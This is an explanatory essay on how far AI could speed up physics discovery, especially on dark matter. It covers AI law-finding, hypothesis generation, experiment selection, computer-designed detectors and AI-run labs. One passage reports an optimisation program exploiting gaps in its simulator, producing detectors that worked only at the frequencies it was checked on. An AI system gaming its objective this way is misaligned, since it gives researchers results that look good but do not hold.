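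A more realistic experiment would place two tiny masses close together, each in a quantum superposition of two positions, and check whether their gravity alone entangles them. Entanglement would count heavily against theories like Oppenheim's, in which gravity is not quantum. But it would support Chandrasekaran's theory, string theory and loop quantum gravity about equally. The preprint's theory describes gravity without matter, so it could not identify dark matter even if it were correct.

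### Finding a law in the data

All of this work starts from known equations. To identify dark matter, an AI would instead have to reason from observations to a law, and there is less evidence that AI can do this.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict very accurately where the planets would go next. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a simple formula that matched its answers. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, the formula should have been Newton's law of gravity. Instead, they got a nonsensical formula, and a different one when they repeated the process on another sample of solar systems.

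The network had learned rules that worked for the orbits it had seen, but not the general law behind them. This is a real weakness, though the network was trained only to continue a sequence of positions. Nobody asked it to propose and test laws, as one can ask a language model with access to a computer to do. One problem in TheoPhysEval comes closer to that task. The agents had to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve, and it is the only problem that none of them solved. Chandra and colleagues included it because researchers often have to infer the physics behind imprecise data. But the wording was also something of a trick, so the failure alone does not show much.

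Machine learning has done better with data from an experiment designed for the purpose. In 2025 physicists at Emory University studied a *dusty plasma*, an electrically charged gas with small dust particles floating in it. They tracked individual particles in three dimensions and trained a neural network to infer the forces on them. The results confirmed that a leading particle attracts the one behind it, while the one behind repels the leader, so the forces are not equal and opposite. The surrounding gas absorbs the difference in momentum. The results also contradicted two common assumptions, that a particle's charge is proportional to its radius and that the range of the force does not depend on the particle's size.

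This is a discovery about nature, and it gives some support to the idea that machines can find laws people have missed. But the physicists had built part of the answer into the network by giving it separate terms for the forces between particles, the drag of the gas and the forces from outside. They also had new measurements of every particle's motion. Astronomers cannot track individual particles of dark matter, and have measured only the combined gravity of enormous numbers of them.

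A direct test of the strong claim would be to train a model only on texts from before 1915 and see whether it arrives at general relativity. The model would have all the evidence Einstein used but not his answer. Success would be very impressive, but failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1915 than companies use to train their leading models, so the model might just be too weak.

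### Can AI systems form new hypotheses?

Chandra and colleagues report that AI agents working on their own have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They suggest this is because a calculation with a definite answer comes late in research, after somebody has constructed a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into a calculation. Daniel Harlow of MIT told Understanding AI that by the time he has something to calculate, he is "like 95% done already". In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents asked for new problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting, and agents that get stuck are bad at switching to an easier problem that is still worth solving.

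But AI systems no longer only carry out instructions. GPT-5.2 Pro guessed the gluon formula before anyone had proved it, and that guess was a hypothesis, though about mathematics rather than nature. Strominger said he felt for a moment that he was working with a creative person. He is not a neutral observer, since he and Craig are now visiting scientists at OpenAI, according to Woit's *OpenAI Conference at KITP*.

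An earlier case shows that having an idea is not enough. In 2025 the physicist Steve Hsu published a paper in *Physics Letters B* whose main idea, he said, came from GPT-5. It concerned whether physicists could modify quantum theory in a certain way without contradicting special relativity. Oppenheim (2025) replied in *We are in the era of Science Slop* that physicists had known the answer for 35 years and, after a closer look, that the paper's approach was also wrong. Neither Hsu nor the journal had noticed these problems.

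Physicists disagree about how long the remaining weaknesses will last. David Kaplan expects AI agents to replace the best theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton within two or three years. Woit, who mentions this forecast in *Some Notes on AI*, thinks it unlikely. Chandra and colleagues say that their remarks about taste are not a prediction. Recent progress supports Kaplan's forecast, at least for calculation: leading models solved about 60% of Raju's problems when he presented preliminary results in September, and Astra was solving nearly all of them by October. Nobody has a comparable measure of progress in choosing good questions.

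Better taste would matter a lot for quantum gravity, where a single good idea might resolve the conflict between two established theories. Dark matter is a different problem because physicists can already invent new particles faster than experimenters can test them, so more theories that fit the recorded data would only add to the list of candidates. From January to October 2026, physicists submitted about 30% more papers on high-energy theory than in the same months of 2025. The largest annual rise in the previous two decades was 8%.

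## How far could greater intelligence reduce or speed up the experiments needed?

With so many theories untested, faster experiments may matter more than faster thinking. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, made this argument about AI in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog, The Technium. The title is his word for the belief that people could solve any problem by thinking about it intelligently enough. Kelly expects "not much" to happen on the day after somebody builds an AI smarter than any human. Nobody can find out how cells age just by reading everything already published, and experiments on living cells can go no faster than the cells themselves. He thinks that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations would not remove that need, because somebody has to check them against the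 real thing.

Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science, perhaps a great deal, and mainly denies that discoveries will be instant, so he does not quite hold the sceptical claim. "Nothing new" is also too strong, since the Joliot-Curies had already photographed the positron without recognising it. The scenario Kelly criticised included solving the protein folding problem, which has largely happened since, though AlphaFold learned from experimenters' measurements.

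The reply *Think Twice* (2013) argues that people often have everything they need for a discovery long before they make it. For example, the Romans could have built a hot-air balloon, but the first famous flight was in 1783. It also suggests that breakthroughs may need surprisingly little data. In one study, half the participants recognised a portrait of Napoleon that had only 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. But the participants already knew what Napoleon looked like, and it takes only 20 bits to pick one face out of a million familiar ones. Physicists can similarly compare their data with a list of dark matter candidates, but several fit equally well and the right one may not be on the list.

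The reply is more convincing about experiments themselves. A superintelligence could run them faster, use less material, run many at once and choose more useful ones. Chemists already have a machine that performs 1,536 experiments at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each compound. To study falling bodies, one could drop a diamond grain the size of a cell in a tiny vacuum chamber instead of weights from a tower.

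Dark matter searches are hard to shrink in this way because the number of collisions depends on the amount of material. If LUX-ZEPLIN's single event was real and typical, seven tonnes of xenon would produce one such event every 220 days, and one gram would produce one about every four million years.

### What limits the returns to intelligence?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the question in economic terms in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He points out that an air force with no spare planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He then lists what would similarly hold back a very intelligent AI: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, inherently unpredictable systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

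Amodei's example of a field short of data is particle physics. Accelerators have given its ingenious researchers too little data to choose between their many theories. He writes that "it is not clear that they would do drastically better if they were superintelligent", except perhaps by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator. This is more cautious than Kelly's version, and Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits over time. He thinks major discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers, because a few people make most such discoveries and many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

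Amodei therefore holds a version of the modest claim, expecting a large speed-up in biology and perhaps a small one in particle physics. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), from the economics blog Marginal Revolution, predicts slower progress because it argues that human failings and legal and institutional constraints will hold it back more than he expects. A reader discussing *Machines of Loving Grace* on the forum LessWrong raises the opposite objection, asking how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. This objection is fair, because nobody knows what a superintelligence could discover from today's data, and it would be a strange coincidence if humans were already close to the limit.

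### Do experiments only save computation?

Some critics of Amodei's view go further, pointing out that the best laws of physics we have fit on a postcard. Someone with those laws and unlimited computing power could in principle calculate how a protein folds or how air flows over a wing, so an experiment on either would only save computation. Engineers have known the equations of air flow since the nineteenth century, and as computers improved, they replaced many wind-tunnel tests with simulations.

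The argument applies only to the consequences of laws already known. Even then, a calculation needs a starting point, because the laws describe how things change. Nobody could use them alone to work out that dogs exist. Experimenters also had to measure about two dozen numbers that these laws depend on, such as the masses of particles, because no accepted theory predicts them.

The known laws and ingredients of physics do not include dark matter. A perfect simulation based on them alone would produce a universe without galaxies, which would show that a law or an ingredient was missing. Each dark matter candidate would add something different, and a theorist could simulate the consequences of every one. But if several candidates matched all the recorded data, the theorist still wouldn't know which one describes our universe.

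The postcard argument is much more useful for designing instruments. Mirrors, magnets and tanks of xenon follow known physical laws, so accurate enough calculations could replace many of the prototypes and trial runs engineers need today.

### Choosing the most informative experiment

A reasoner can also calculate which experiment is likely to teach the most. Uncertainty about which theory is true can be measured in bits by the *entropy*,

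H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each theory. Two equally likely theories have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of zero. An experiment's *expected information gain* is the average amount by which its result will reduce the entropy.

Suppose that theories A and B are equally likely, and a laboratory can afford only one of two experiments. It could repeat an earlier search with the same material, or try a new material that only the particles predicted by theory A would be likely to disturb. This table uses invented probabilities of a signal.

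| | Same material | New material |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a signal if A is true | 80% | 90% |
| Chance of a signal if B is true | 60% | 5% |
| Odds after a signal | 1.3 to 1 for A | 18 to 1 for A |
| Odds after no signal | 2 to 1 for B | 9.5 to 1 for B |
| Expected information gain | 0.035 bits | 0.62 bits |

The laboratory would have to run the first experiment at least 18 times to expect as much information as from one run of the second, so the second is the better choice even if it costs five times as much. This is why physicists want to look for LUX-ZEPLIN's event in argon as well as collect more data in xenon.

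The calculation can only be as good as the list of theories it uses. It adds nothing to an experiment's score for the chance of revealing something nobody has imagined, unless the reasoner sets aside some probability for unknown theories. A laboratory that always chose the experiment with the highest score might never have put uranium salts in a drawer with a photographic plate, which is how Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity.

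### When each result guides the next test

The savings can grow when a reasoner chooses each test after seeing the result of the last, which computer scientists call *active learning*. Suppose a sensor has 1,000 settings and works only above an unknown threshold. Testing the middle setting rules out half the possibilities, whether or not the sensor works there. Repeating this on the remaining range finds the threshold within ten tests, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. An experimenter who chose settings at random would need about 670 tests on average to be certain of the threshold, because the tests would have to include the settings immediately on either side of it. Ten random tests would typically leave about 170 possibilities.

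This works so well because each test of the sensor gives information about hundreds of other settings. In an axion search, by contrast, finding nothing in one frequency band reveals almost nothing about the others. If the axion is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 bands, physicists will have to search about 500 on average, in any order. Only a better prior can reduce that number. If a theorist could show by calculation that the axion must be in one of 100 particular bands, the average would fall to about 50.

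Many laboratory instruments are more like the sensor, but with many settings that affect one another. An AI system at the Australian National University learned to make a Bose–Einstein condensate, a cloud of atoms typically less than a billionth of a degree above absolute zero. One of its developers told Lab Manager that a simple program would have needed longer than the age of the universe to try every combination of settings. No physicist would search that way, so the comparison does not show how much faster the AI was than a person.

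### Detectors designed by computer

LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves, measures tiny changes in the lengths of two four-kilometre arms. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a computer program to search for better designs. The program worked with a grid of mirrors, beam splitters and light sources. Making a mirror completely transparent has the same effect as removing it, so the program could change the whole layout by adjusting numbers, up to 187 of them in a three-by-three grid. It started from thousands of designs, repeatedly improved the most promising ones, and removed parts that made no difference.

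The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or 170 years on a single processor. It produced 50 designs that were more sensitive in simulations than Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's present detectors, even after the team had tuned Voyager for each target. A more sensitive detector can detect events farther away in every direction, so the number it records grows roughly with the cube of its sensitivity. One design for studying what happens after neutron stars merge was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager. If it worked as simulated, it could record about as many events in one year as Voyager would in 69.

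Some of the program's early solutions exploited gaps in the simulation. When the researchers checked the sensitivity at too few frequencies, the program produced detectors that worked only at those frequencies. The simplified designs also had too much noise from the heat of their mirrors, so the team had to optimise them again with a longer minimum distance between the mirrors. Krenn and colleagues write that the method needs a huge number of possible designs, a reliable and fairly fast simulator, and a precise goal. They suggest that searches for dark matter and dark energy could meet these conditions. But to set a precise goal for a dark matter detector, someone has to say which kind of particle it should look for.

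Rana Adhikari says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that one of the computer's ideas would have made LIGO 10 or 15% more sensitive from the start. Detections rise with the cube of sensitivity, so LIGO would have made a third to a half more of them. The idea was to add a three-kilometre ring in which light circulates before it reaches the detector, and his team needed months to understand why it helped. It seems to use principles for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier and nobody had tried. This is a good example of the kind of discovery *Think Twice* predicts, one that could be made by combining existing ideas.

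Physicists have built at least one such design on a smaller scale. Krenn's software found a simpler way to entangle particles that had never interacted, though Krenn at first thought the design must be wrong. In 2024, a team in China led by Xiao-Song Ma built the experiment and showed that the design worked.

### Experiments that run overnight

AI can also operate the equipment. At Yale, Logan Wright's team studies how laser pulses of different shapes affect a rubidium atom. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes how Claude controls the pulses and collects the data, while people can send suggestions from a phone app. The experiment can do in one night what would take a person a week, partly because it runs while people sleep.

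QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers out of single atoms, used Claude to work out how to fix faults in its lasers. The lasers have to stay at a very precise frequency, and a disturbance can stop the computer. *ИИ научился настраивать квантовый компьютер, и делает это гораздо быстрее человека* (2026) reports that four specialists had spent three weeks writing a recovery program, which could handle only the faults they had foreseen. In the new experiment, engineers caused faults on a test laser and let Claude try repairs, sometimes all night. They turned what it learned into an ordinary control program, which succeeded in 695 of 700 tests. Most repairs took less than six seconds, compared with five to ten minutes for a specialist. According to The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process*, Claude also set up a laser of a second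 wavelength in one unattended night, which would normally take weeks.

Other AI agents plan whole series of measurements. In *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026), an agent formed hypotheses, revised its plans as results came in and recovered from failed measurements. Newer models did much better than older ones on one of the tests. *End-to-end autonomous scientific discovery on a real optical platform* (2026) describes a system that reproduced a well-known optics experiment on different equipment.

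In all of these experiments, a measurement takes little time once somebody has set it up, so people's decisions and working hours cause much of the delay. Faster thinking therefore helps a lot, but it would help much less with an experiment that has to wait for something to happen in nature.

### Building and waiting

Large instruments take years to build before they record anything. Each approval date in this table is when the project's funders first officially backed it.

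| Project | First official approval | Main survey or search began | Planned observing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DESI | 2012 | 2021 | five years |
| LUX-ZEPLIN | 2014 | 2021 | 1,000 days of data |
| Euclid | 2011 | 2024 | six years |

LIGO took even longer. According to Quanta Magazine, construction began in 1994 and the first detection came in 2015, after a four-year shutdown to improve the detectors.

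Some of this delay comes from politics and funding. Governments had to agree to spend about €1.4 billion on the Euclid space telescope. It was due to launch on a Russian rocket until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and it launched on an American one the next year. A superintelligence might find faster ways to design and assemble a telescope, but it would still depend on other people for approval, funding and a rocket.

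Once an instrument is built, it still needs time to collect data. If dark matter causes one event every 220 days in LUX-ZEPLIN, collecting ten events will take about six years on average. A detector ten times as large would need about 220 days. A galaxy survey must observe four times as long to halve its random errors.

A hypothetical project shows how much faster thinking could help by itself. Suppose the project takes 15 years, of which the team spends 3 on thinking, 7 on construction and 5 on observing. Thinking then takes up 20% of the time. If a fraction f of a project becomes k times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

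1 / [(1 − f) + f/k].

Computer engineers call this *Amdahl's law*. If thinking becomes instant, f is 0.2 and f/k is zero, so the project finishes only 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. The next two rows of the table add faster construction and a better design.

| Hypothetical project | Thinking | Construction | Observing | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it is now | 3 years | 7 years | 5 years | 15 years | 1 |
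| Instant thinking | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 1.25 |
| Construction also five times faster | 0 | 1.4 | 5 | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| Design also halves the observing time | 0 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

The 1.25 figure probably underestimates what intelligence could do, because it applies only if the team carries out the same project. A better reasoner might find that an existing detector could answer the question, or choose an experiment that is 18 times as informative. Much of the construction time also goes on finding faults and changing designs, which is partly thinking. But even a reasoner that made every right decision immediately would have to wait for the remaining physical work.

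### If robots did the building

Automated construction would therefore matter more than faster thinking in this example. It already works on a small scale. *Vision-Language Agents for Active Perception in Optics Laboratories* (2026) describes robots that assembled and aligned a tabletop laser cavity, then realigned it after researchers disturbed it. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, expects robotic assembly to cut the setup time for some optical experiments from days to hours or minutes.

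Laboratory robots still need help when something unexpected happens. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials overnight. A jammed rack or a spilled sample can stop the work until a graduate student wakes up and logs in to fix it. Excavating a cavern and assembling a detector a mile underground would be far harder to automate.

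If robots could build detectors cheaply, physicists would have less need to choose experiments carefully. A thousand axion cavities, each tuned to its own band, could finish a search in the time one cavity spends on a single band. A hundred copies of LUX-ZEPLIN could collect its 1,000 days of data in ten days. But they would need about 1,000 tonnes of xenon, more than ten years of the world's present production. Xenon makes up less than a ten-millionth of the air, so robots would also have to build many more plants to extract it.

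More telescopes would help with dark energy too, but some observations cannot be sped up. The expansion of space stretches both the light from a distant supernova and the time over which we see it change, so a supernova at a redshift of 1 appears to brighten and fade half as fast as a nearby one. Astronomers have to watch for months to follow it from beginning to end, however many telescopes they have.
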